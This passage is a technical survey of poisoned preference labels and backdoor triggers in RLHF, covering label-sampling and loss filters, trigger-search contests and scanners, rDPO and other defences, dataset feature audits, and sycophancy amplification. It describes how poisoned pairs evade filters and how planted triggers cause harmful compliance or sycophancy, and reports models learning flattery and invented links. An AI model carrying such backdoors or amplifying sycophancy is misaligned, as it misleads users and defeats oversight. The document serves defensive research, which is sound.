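Trusted raters can relabel a sample of pairs to look for poisoned labels. If they disagree with honest labels as often as InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another, a random sample is nearly useless against a narrow attack. With 500 poisoned pairs in 100,000, relabelling 1,000 random pairs would produce about 276 disagreements, of which 4 would involve poisoned pairs. Sampling by topic works much better. If all 500 poisoned pairs concern one topic with only 100 honest pairs, relabelling 30 of its 600 pairs should produce about 20 disagreements, compared with 8 in a clean topic. Covering 200 topics this way takes 6,000 judgements.

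Sampling by topic fails if the poisoned pairs share a phrase but no topic, or if an honest person might have chosen the same label. In PoisonBench's attack on helpfulness, the two responses in the altered pairs had similar average scores for overall quality (14.35 and 14.15), so a trusted rater asked which was better overall would have had little reason to object to either label.

Reward models can do the second labelling more cheaply. A developer trains several on data from different sources, then looks for pairs where they disagree with one another or with the recorded label. The accuracy figures in *Best-of-Venom* allow a rough estimate of how well this works. The clean reward model disagreed with the label on 28% of ordinary Anthropic pairs and on about 48% of poisoned ones, averaged over the mix of planted pairs. On the Reddit data the figures were 27% and 39%. The gap is small partly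 because a capable language model wrote the planted responses, and many were better than the responses they were paired with. If every source contains poisoned pairs, all the reward models may learn the same preference and agree with one another.

Loss-based filters flag pairs with a high training loss, where the reward model scores the recorded winner barely above the loser or below it. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested filters based on reward scores against poisoned preference data for image generation. When set to flag 5% of clean pairs, a filter on the reward gap caught 4.5% of the poisoned ones, slightly worse than flagging pairs at random. A filter that flagged low scores on the winning image caught 8.6%.

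Both filters had looked better on AUROC, a common summary measure that gives the chance that a random poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a random clean one. They scored about 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. There is reason to expect the same problem with text, although text may behave differently from images. In the BenchDoor experiments, the trained models gave the planted response a higher probability than its rival in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. Pairs learned this well will probably have a low loss by the end of training.

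Clustering filters look for groups of pairs that are too similar, such as hundreds that mention the same name. PoisonBench's statistics suggest that a word count would have found some of its attacks. In the clean training data, one of the brand names appeared 56 times in winning responses and 53 times in losing ones. Altering 3% of the 160,800 pairs added that name to roughly 4,800 winning responses. Each altered response looks natural by itself, so a person reading them one at a time could miss the pattern. A word count is much less effective when the planted pairs share a theme but no particular words.

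Fu and colleagues also tried a general quality filter, which kept only the 10% of pairs with the best instruction-following scores. With the filter, the trigger lowered Llama-3-8b's helpfulness by 8.4 points, compared with 48.0 when the model was trained on the full dataset. However, a random tenth of the data would also have contained about a tenth as many poisoned pairs, so it is unclear how much selecting pairs by quality helped.

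A small set of verified pairs is most useful for calibrating the other checks. It shows how often a filter flags labels known to be honest, and which of two opposed groups of raters to believe. It is a weak test of the finished reward model. If 0.6% of 1,000 verified pairs concern the poisoned topic, getting all six wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs is about 1.4 points. If the poison depends on an unknown phrase, the verified set probably won't contain that phrase.

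### Most flagged pairs are innocent

Even a filter far better than those in *The Alignment Illusion* would flag mostly clean pairs. Suppose 500 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the clean pairs. It flags 450 poisoned pairs and 4,975 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. With the 8.6% detection rate from the image experiments, it would flag 43 poisoned pairs and the same 4,975 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

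A second check can help a great deal, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table shows how many pairs remain suspect when both checks must agree. The last row assumes that a trusted rater disagrees with 27.4% of honest labels and 72.6% of poisoned ones.

| Checks that must agree | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
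| Two equally good filters with independent errors | 405 | 249 | 62% |
| Two equally good filters that share half their false alarms | 405 | 2,488 | 14% |
| One filter, then one trusted rater | 327 | 1,363 | 19% |

In practice, it is hard to find filters whose errors are independent. Two filters that react to unusual prompts will tend to flag the same honest pairs, so a word count and a rater's track record probably make a better combination than two reward models trained on similar data. Requiring two filters to agree also lets more poison through. Even if they are independent, they miss 95 poisoned pairs, compared with 50 for one filter.

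A developer who only wants a clean dataset can drop all 5,425 flagged pairs without working out which are poisoned. This removes 90% of the poisoned pairs and 5% of the clean ones. That is usually a good trade, given that Shen and colleagues' reward models kept most of their accuracy even with 30% of the labels flipped.

Dropping the flagged pairs works when the remaining honest labels on a topic outweigh the surviving poisoned ones. If the topic had 100 honest pairs and the filter removed 5% of them, 95 remain against 50 poisoned pairs, and the honest ranking should recover. If it had only 40 honest pairs, about 38 remain, and the poisoned ranking still prevails. More honest pairs are lost if the filter's false alarms concentrate on that topic, which is likely if the topic is rare and the filter is sensitive to rarity. The developer should check which topics the dropped pairs come from and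 collect new labels for any that have lost a large share.

The number of surviving poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the dataset. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to poison even large models. That result concerns pretraining and fine-tuning, and may not apply to preference labels.

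It is reasonable to drop a pair on weak evidence, but not to accuse the person who labelled it. If a developer dismissed contractors over single flagged pairs at the 8% rate, more than nine in ten of those dismissals would be over honest labels.

### Searching a trained model for its trigger

An auditor who receives only the finished model has no labels to check, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of planted sycophancy. The model answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but accepts the user's suggestion if a certain phrase comes first. Its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%.

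Most trigger searches add candidate phrases to many prompts, measure how often the feared behaviour appears, and keep the phrases that increase it most. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ different five-token phrases, so a practical method has to discard nearly all of them without trying them.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five 7-billion-parameter models that had gone through RLHF on poisoned data. The conditions helped the entrants. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the data and told entrants that each model had a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. They also provided a clean reward model for scoring the answers and, later, hints about what the triggers looked like.

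Even so, only one of the 12 valid submissions contained an exact trigger. The same entrant found all but the last character of another. The scoring added up the average rewards across the five models, so a lower total meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the planted ones. The best team reached −33.4, while five of the 12 submissions scored above zero.

The top two teams compared the numerical representations of tokens across the five sibling models, expecting the tokens in a model's trigger to have shifted most. For four of the models, the winning team used this to cut the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. Auditors can rarely make this comparison, because it requires sibling models that differ only in their poison. For one model, the winning team also found a phrase that worked better than the planted trigger but shared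 no tokens with it. A phrase that produces harmful behaviour may therefore reflect an ordinary weakness of the model rather than poisoning.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, studied a harder and more realistic case, in which the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but has no clean sibling model and no training data. They built about 800 poisoned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test whether the planted trigger could be identified, they added it to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17. According to the abstract, this method recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", but the test shows only that an auditor could often recognise a trigger that was already in the pool. Three methods that construct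 a phrase using the model's gradients never recovered a trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are phrases that bypass a model's safety training without any poisoning.

Ranking also fails when almost any candidate causes the behaviour. In one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates produced the planted error, so the real trigger's top rank was uninformative. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how sensitive the link between the input and the model's weights was for the behaviour. Planted triggers suppressed this sensitivity more than most jailbreaks did, and a threshold on it removed most of the false candidates while keeping nearly all the real triggers. Poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, also shifted by up to 10%, but the researchers measured that shift against a matching clean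 model, which they assume the auditor doesn't have.

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that generates candidate triggers without guessing. Language models memorise some of their training data, and models with triggers seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner makes the model produce text that resembles its training data and collects fragments that keep recurring. It then tests whether each fragment makes the model's output more uniform and different from usual, and whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. When outputs from 12 small poisoned models closely matched training examples, the examples matched most often all contained the trigger. The scanner may not need the exact phrase, because parts of a trigger often work. In the smallest model tested, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the behaviour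 about half the time.

According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the poisoned models in the harder of its two tasks, which involved insecure code. Thirteen models is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. The base-rate problem applies here too, because someone scanning thousands of public models, nearly all of them clean, would need a very low false alarm rate.

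The scanner also assumes that the model learned its trigger through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the poisoned text. ToxScreen's models learned their triggers that way too. In classic RLHF, the poisoned pairs train the reward model, and the policy may never be trained on their text. The policy would then have less poisoned text to memorise, so a scan that finds nothing is probably weaker evidence against poisoned preference labels than against poisoned fine-tuning data.

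Triggers based on meaning are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a model that reacted to users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had any connection with the trigger, and it would not have set off the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to the kind of situation that triggers it, which worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

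Auditors don't always need to find the exact trigger, because a poisoned model can also respond to similar inputs. In one ToxScreen model, the trigger was a set of phrases about one American politician, but the names of others also worked up to 97% of the time. In PoisonBench, triggers that named certain years also worked with later years that were absent from the training data. An auditor who tries a range of topics and settings therefore has some chance of finding an input close enough to the trigger to work.

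### Training methods that tolerate bad labels

Finding poisoned labels would be unnecessary if training could ignore them. Several methods are described as robust to bad labels, but most assume that the errors are random. Fu and colleagues tested one of these, rDPO, which adjusts DPO for a known rate of random label flips. Their measure of attack success averaged 29.96 with ordinary DPO and 28.59 with rDPO.

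The formula for rDPO suggests why it helps so little. Since random flips pull preferences towards 50%, the method stretches them back out. When one response wins a share $\tilde p$ of the recorded comparisons and the assumed flip rate is $\varepsilon$, rDPO trains towards

$$p = \frac{\tilde p - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

If planted labels make up five-sixths of the data on some topic and the honest labels all disagree with them, the planted response wins 83% of the recorded comparisons. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, rDPO raises that to 92%, making the planted preference stronger. *The Alignment Illusion* similarly argues that regularisation, which limits how strongly a model fits its data, can shrink the planted preference but leaves its direction unchanged, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it.

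IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting, did better in Fu's test, cutting the average to 22.69. But the models it produced also moved further from their clean versions when no trigger was present.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards has no preference labels to poison, and calls the method robust to preference poisoning by construction. This is an advantage for mathematics and code. But no simple rule can distinguish flattery from tactful advice, so developers still tend to use human preferences for judgements like that.

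Separating data sources looks more promising for those qualities. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned model's responses, it picked few with the planted opinion until most of the candidates contained it. A developer relying on this protection needs to be confident that at least one source is clean, which requires checking it.

Finding the trigger or the poisoned pairs also makes it possible to repair a model after training. Fu and colleagues tested two ways of removing a planted behaviour, one that requires knowing the trigger and one that requires the poisoned pairs. In one poisoned model, the trigger had produced a certain name in 7,397 of 8,552 responses. The first method reduced this to 18 and the second to zero, compared with 36 for a clean model.

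## Describing what a preference dataset rewards

Most biases in a preference dataset reflect the labellers' sincere preferences, so an auditor has no saboteur or planted phrase to look for. The auditor can instead describe in plain words how the winning responses differ from the losing ones, then check the description for anything the developer didn't intend.

### Checking a list of named attributes

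The older method tests a list of attributes chosen in advance. Sharma and colleagues used it in 2023 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They asked Claude 2 to suggest attributes that might sway a rater, such as being truthful, empathetic or in agreement with the user, and merged the duplicates. GPT-4 then judged which response in each pair had more of each attribute, and a logistic regression estimated how much having more of an attribute changed a response's chance of being preferred.

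Using only these judgements, the regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels correctly. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the list of attributes seems to have left out little that a large model could use. The team also refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and again with individual attributes removed. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the strongest predictors, though sounding authoritative was sometimes stronger.

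A list like this can only catch faults that someone has already thought of. Probably nobody would have thought to include "emphasises environmental sustainability", which has one of the largest effects in the public Community Alignment dataset.

### Learning the list from the data

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that effect with a method that derives the attributes from the responses themselves. The researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, and then followed three more steps.

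1. **Learn the features.** An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$, which represents how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, trained separately for each dataset, rewrites this difference as 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A feature for emojis would be positive if response A used more of them, negative if B did, and zero if neither used any.

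2. **Name them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart. It does this five times with different samples. GPT-5 mini then judges 300 other pairs using only the proposed name, and the team keeps the name whose judgements correlate best with the feature's real values. If even the best correlation could easily be chance, they drop the feature. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features survived, depending on the dataset.

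3. **Regress the labels on them.** For each feature $j$, the team fits

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of interest. Length is in the formula because raters often favour longer answers. The team reports each effect as a change in win rate, comparing responses that have more of the feature with those that have less, at equal length.

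The first two steps don't use the labels, so they show only what a dataset can measure. The third step shows what its annotators preferred. For example, if both responses in every pair flatter the user, the labels can't show whether annotators like flattery.

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether the model was willing to answer. Community Alignment drew four responses at a time from a single model instructed to express diverse values, so they differ in content, such as how much weight they give to tradition or the environment. A developer can check how the responses differ before paying for any labels, and generate more varied ones if an important contrast is missing.

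### What seven datasets reward

The table shows some of the effects that Movva and colleagues report. LMArena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public data, and the Reddit labels come from upvotes.

| Dataset | The response… | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
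| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |
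| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | fulfils requests that break content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

Three of the five strongest preferences in LMArena are potentially unsafe. Its users voted heavily against refusals, including correct refusals of toxic requests, and they also voted against responses that avoided sexual content. The second preference remained after every pair containing an explicit refusal was removed. HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference about harmful requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets, as many do, trains on contradictory signals.

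HH-RLHF's bias against expressions of uncertainty is easier to overlook. Annotators may have wanted a direct answer only where one was possible, but a reward model could learn to penalise all doubt. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work that found training on this dataset makes models more overconfident.

Across five of the datasets, a handful of features predicted the annotators' labels with an average AUROC of 0.672 (guessing gives 0.5). Reward models given the full text averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward models' improvement over guessing. This share ranged from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena.

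The low figure for HH-RLHF is surprising, because Sharma and colleagues' named attributes nearly matched a large preference model on part of the same data. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different samples and measures. A likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4 read the user's prompt when it judged each attribute, whereas the embeddings covered only the responses. Whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said. None of the named features that Movva and colleagues list for any of the seven datasets describes agreement with the user's beliefs, so an auditor worried about sycophancy should also test for it by name.

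Language models can also propose the attributes directly. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, shows a model individual response pairs and asks for principles that explain the choices. In Movva's comparison, 28 of its top 50 principles predicted the labels, compared with 43 of 50 for the sparse features. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses. Its principles tended to be more general, though, and the two methods identified partly different attributes.

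### Names and correlated features

A feature's name is a guess about what a set of numbers represents, and the test for keeping a name is lenient. With 300 judgements and a correction for testing 32 features, a name passes if its correlation with the feature is at least about 0.18. At that threshold, the name accounts for only about 3% of the feature's variation.

Some evidence suggests that the names are meaningful. When Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose a response, their explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. Still, Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before trusting a name.

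Even an accurate feature name may not identify what annotators were reacting to, because the regression examines one feature at a time and controls only for length. The sustainability effect, for example, probably reflects annotators rejecting advice they hadn't asked for. In one pair, someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response told them to rent or buy second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in conversations where it matters.

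Regression can't determine which of two features raters cared about if the features nearly always occur together. To find out, an auditor needs new pairs of responses that differ in only one of the features, and can present them to either annotators or the reward model.

### Relabelling by feature

Since every pair has a value for every feature, a developer can trace a suspicious preference to the pairs that express it. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winning and losing responses, and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Changes in the other scores, including maths and instruction following, were within the margin of error.

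The original 8.9% is far worse than guessing, so the reward model had evidently learned to prefer unsafe answers. The repair closely resembles a poisoning attack in reverse. It is incomplete, since the repaired model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. Nobody trained a policy with the repaired model, so we don't know whether the policy would refuse dangerous requests or whether it would start refusing harmless ones too.

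### Predicting what a model will learn

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted what a model would learn from a preference dataset, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs used to train the OLMo family of open models.

Their sparse autoencoder reads the activations of the model they are about to train, so its features are concepts that the model already represents. They group features that tend to occur together, then search the data in two ways. One search groups pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response won, and then asks which side the labels favour. The other groups pairs by prompt. For a group of prompts $k$ and a response concept $m$, the score is

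$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar u_m(\text{pairs in } k) - \bar u_m(\text{all other pairs})$$

where $u_m$ measures how much more strongly the concept appears in the winning response than in the losing one. Grouping by prompt can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice. Subtracting the average for all other pairs removes tendencies common to the whole dataset, such as winning responses being longer.

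The predictions matched the actual changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9 for the first search and 0.58 for the search by prompt, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison used prompts from Dolci, so it is weaker evidence about how the model behaves on unfamiliar prompts.

The first search showed that Dolci rewards complying with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe on standard tests. The search by prompt showed that training on Dolci also taught the model to flatter people who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, and to add links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. Scores on general sycophancy benchmarks barely changed after training, so ordinary testing would have missed the physics flattery. Another cluster contained fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish, which probably no one would think to test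 for in advance.

Bhalla's team works at Goodfire, which is building these techniques into its model-development platform, Silico. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the research, also invites readers to sign up for the platform. It includes the 0.9 figure but omits the 0.58, even though the physics, link and fan-fiction examples all came from the search with the lower figure. Goodfire also promises in the announcement to predict what "RL will amplify", but the experiments used DPO. The examples are easier to trust because anyone can look them up in Dolci.

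These lessons were easier to find than to remove. The most successful remedy for the safety problem, subtracting a multiple of a concept's score from the training reward, worked fairly consistently on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Among four behaviours found by the search by prompt, the best remedy produced a statistically reliable improvement in only one, the invented links. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs did not stop DPO from making the model more likely to write such stories. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of these stories in the earlier supervised fine-tuning data, and suspect that other creative-writing pairs amplified what the model had already learned there. Correcting the preference labels may therefore leave a behaviour in place if an earlier training stage also taught it.

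### How rare a bias can be before it disappears

Suppose the two responses differ in flattery in 1,000 pairs, and the more flattering one wins 60% of them. If raters were indifferent to flattery, the win rate would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points, so 60% is about six standard errors above chance. With only 30 such pairs, the standard error is 9.1 points, and 60% is only about one standard error above chance. Indifferent raters would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

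An auditor needs about 200 pairs that differ in flattery to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate at the 5% significance level. Correcting for a search through 32 features raises that number to about 400. Many of the prompt clusters in *Anatomy of Post-Training* make up about 0.1% of the data. At that rate, 400 relevant pairs would require a dataset of 400,000 pairs, and Dolci would supply only 260 relevant ones.

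Correlated labels weaken the evidence here too. If 20 raters had each labelled 50 of the 1,000 pairs, and labels from the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, the result would be 2.6 standard errors from chance instead of six.

Rare biases are much easier to find when they are strong. If the flattering response is preferred in 27 of 30 pairs, the result is more than four standard errors from chance. This is probably why the fan fiction showed up, since the preferred responses in those pairs contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals. Mild biases in rare situations are likely to go unnoticed, but they can still matter. A 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, which ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$ would turn into a 58-fold increase in the odds of the flattering response.

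The sparse autoencoder may also never learn a feature for a rare bias. Four of the 32 features are active in a typical pair, so the average feature is active in one pair in eight. The rarest one that Movva and colleagues list occurs in about 1% of pairs. They found that using 128 features on Community Alignment raised the number of distinct, well-named ones from 24 to 72, but also produced more duplicates. An auditor could also run the analysis separately on a sensitive subject, such as relationship advice, so that other subjects don't take up any of the features. If the subject has only 30 informative pairs, though, the developer will still have to collect more.

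### Deciding that a preference is a fault

The regression measures the size of a preference, but someone still has to decide whether it is a problem. It can be a problem even when nobody made a mistake, because tastes differ. Community Alignment's annotators strongly favoured lists over prose on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer prose. Training on the average gives those people a worse assistant.

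Refusals are more contentious. In one of the LMArena pairs that the refusal feature picked out most strongly, the user asked for a script about a cartoon character's indigestion, and the losing response declined, partly because the character is a minor. A voter might reasonably have found that absurd, but a developer could also reasonably want the model to be cautious. Reversing the label replaces the voter's judgement with the developer's, so the developer should at least write down the rule for reversing labels and read a sample of the pairs it changes.

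Preference labels miss some harms that develop over months. An annotator compares two possible next replies, usually within minutes, even when the pair comes from the middle of a long conversation. When a user is lonely, the annotator may sensibly prefer the warmer reply every time. The labels would not show whether six months of such replies led the user to stop calling friends.

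## Testing the reward model before and during training

A tester can use a description of the preference data to predict what a reward model will favour, then check that prediction before training any policy on the model's scores.

### Scoring pairs that differ in one property

The basic method compares the scores of two responses that differ in a single property, such as flattery. Changing only that property is hard, because a language model asked to make an answer more flattering may also make it longer. To address this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer to strengthen the property, then to rewrite the result to make a new baseline, so both versions carry traces of machine rewriting.

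*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* calculates two rates for each of five properties: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The skew rate is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the property. The miscalibration rate measures how far the model's choices depart from those of human raters, who judged 100 pairs for each property. A high miscalibration rate is more concerning than a high skew rate, which may be harmless because people may also prefer, for example, a well-structured answer.

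Sycophancy depends on what the user said, so it makes sense to keep the two answers fixed and change the prompt. Let $x$ be a neutral question and $x'$ the same question with the user's wrong guess added. Let $a$ be the answer that matches the guess and $c$ the correct one. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, but score gaps are:

$$D = \big[r(x',a)-r(x',c)\big]-\big[r(x,a)-r(x,c)\big]$$

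Suppose the reward model scores the wrong answer 1.5 below the correct one on the neutral question, but only 0.3 below when the user has suggested the wrong answer. Then $D$ is 1.2. The reward model still ranks the correct answer first, so it passes an accuracy test. But if the reference policy gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, ideal training would produce the wrong answer about 5% of the time when the user suggests it, and almost never on the neutral question.

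The tester also has to decide which properties to vary. A description of the training data is a good place to start, and a language model can search for more. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* uses a language model to repeatedly propose and refine candidate biases. This method found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content. A person listing possible biases by hand would probably have included invented content but missed redundant spacing.

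### A trial run with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling tests the reward model on the policy's own responses, whereas paired tests use responses the tester wrote, which may be unlike anything the policy would write. The tester draws, say, 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, scores them all with the reward model, and uses the same samples to find which responses it would select at $n$ = 1, 4, 16 and 64. For each $n$, the tester records the selected responses' average reward, length, expressed confidence, agreement with the user and correctness, using people or a separate model to judge the last three.

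Training will probably increase the properties that rise with the reward. A property can rise with the reward on some groups of prompts and fall on others, as may have happened in Anthropic's test of its preference model, so it helps to look at each group separately.

Best-of-n applies limited pressure because it moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 0.6 for $n = 4$ and 3.2 for $n = 64$. If the developer expects training to move the policy further than that, the trial covers only the early part of the run.

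Best-of-n is also unaffected by the size of the reward gaps, because it depends only on which response ranks first. Doubling every score would change none of its choices, but in reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty it would have the same effect as halving $\beta$. A tester should therefore record the spread of the scores and the planned $\beta$ as well as the rankings.

### How a small reward gap grows

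Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward makes a behaviour more common. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with a false premise and 0 if it corrects it. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the change in how often the model agrees. The covariance on the right is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. The covariance is taken over responses from the reference policy, so a tester can estimate the direction of the drift before training.

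For a yes-or-no behaviour, the right side becomes $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z(x)$, where $p$ is how often the reference policy agrees, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting responses.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false premise 40% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of agreement start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Training multiplies them by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or 7.39, which gives 4.93. The optimal policy therefore agrees 83% of the time.

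The starting rate also matters. If the reference policy agreed only 1% of the time, the same gap would raise the rate to 7%. Preference training therefore has less sycophancy to amplify in a model that is already confident of the facts.

When the penalty is strong, the change is roughly $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the mean gap, which is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing responses have the higher average reward (the mean-gap condition). With $\beta = 1$, the same gap of 0.2 raises agreement from 40% to only 45%.

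The 83% example is simplified. Real training may stop well short of the ideal policy, and real scores vary within each group. That variation can reverse the result, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose the average gap is still 0.2, but scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 among agreeing answers and 0.25 among correcting ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy agrees only 26% of the time, because the best corrections outscore nearly all the agreeing answers. A tester should therefore compare the top of each score distribution as well as the averages.

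### From biased labels to the gap

Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, this equals the mean reward gap between the two responses. If raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in every such pair, the gap is 0.2, which is enough for the rise from 40% to 83%.

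If the model doesn't fit exactly, the gap may be smaller than the bias. Suppose all the win rates lie between 20% and 80%, and the fitted rates are off by 2 percentage points on average. The paper's bound then guarantees a gap of at least 0.075 instead of 0.2. With an average error of 5 points, it no longer guarantees any gap.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second problem is worst when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, so having someone else do the labelling should reduce it.

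The experiments support the link between the reward gap and the drift, with some reservations. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on a similar share of prompts for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from. However, the team used different instructions to produce the two groups of responses, so part of the gap may exist because the agreeing responses sounded warmer or more assertive. The team also didn't control for length.

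### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops training from making the policy more sycophantic than the reference policy, while changing the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false premise:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

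In the simple example, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 cancels the gap exactly and leaves the policy agreeing 40% of the time. This prevents amplification but doesn't fix the reference policy, which was already wrong on 40% of answers.

Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with a false premise, because calculating a separate one for each prompt would take a lot of computation. Either version needs a detector that recognises both explicit and implied agreement. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the policy to endorse false beliefs in wording that the detector misses. The team didn't train a model with the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

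### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied paired tests to five public reward models. One led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, three were close behind, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

To test a reward model for sycophancy, researchers kept only the questions on which it gave the correct answer the highest score when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

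| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

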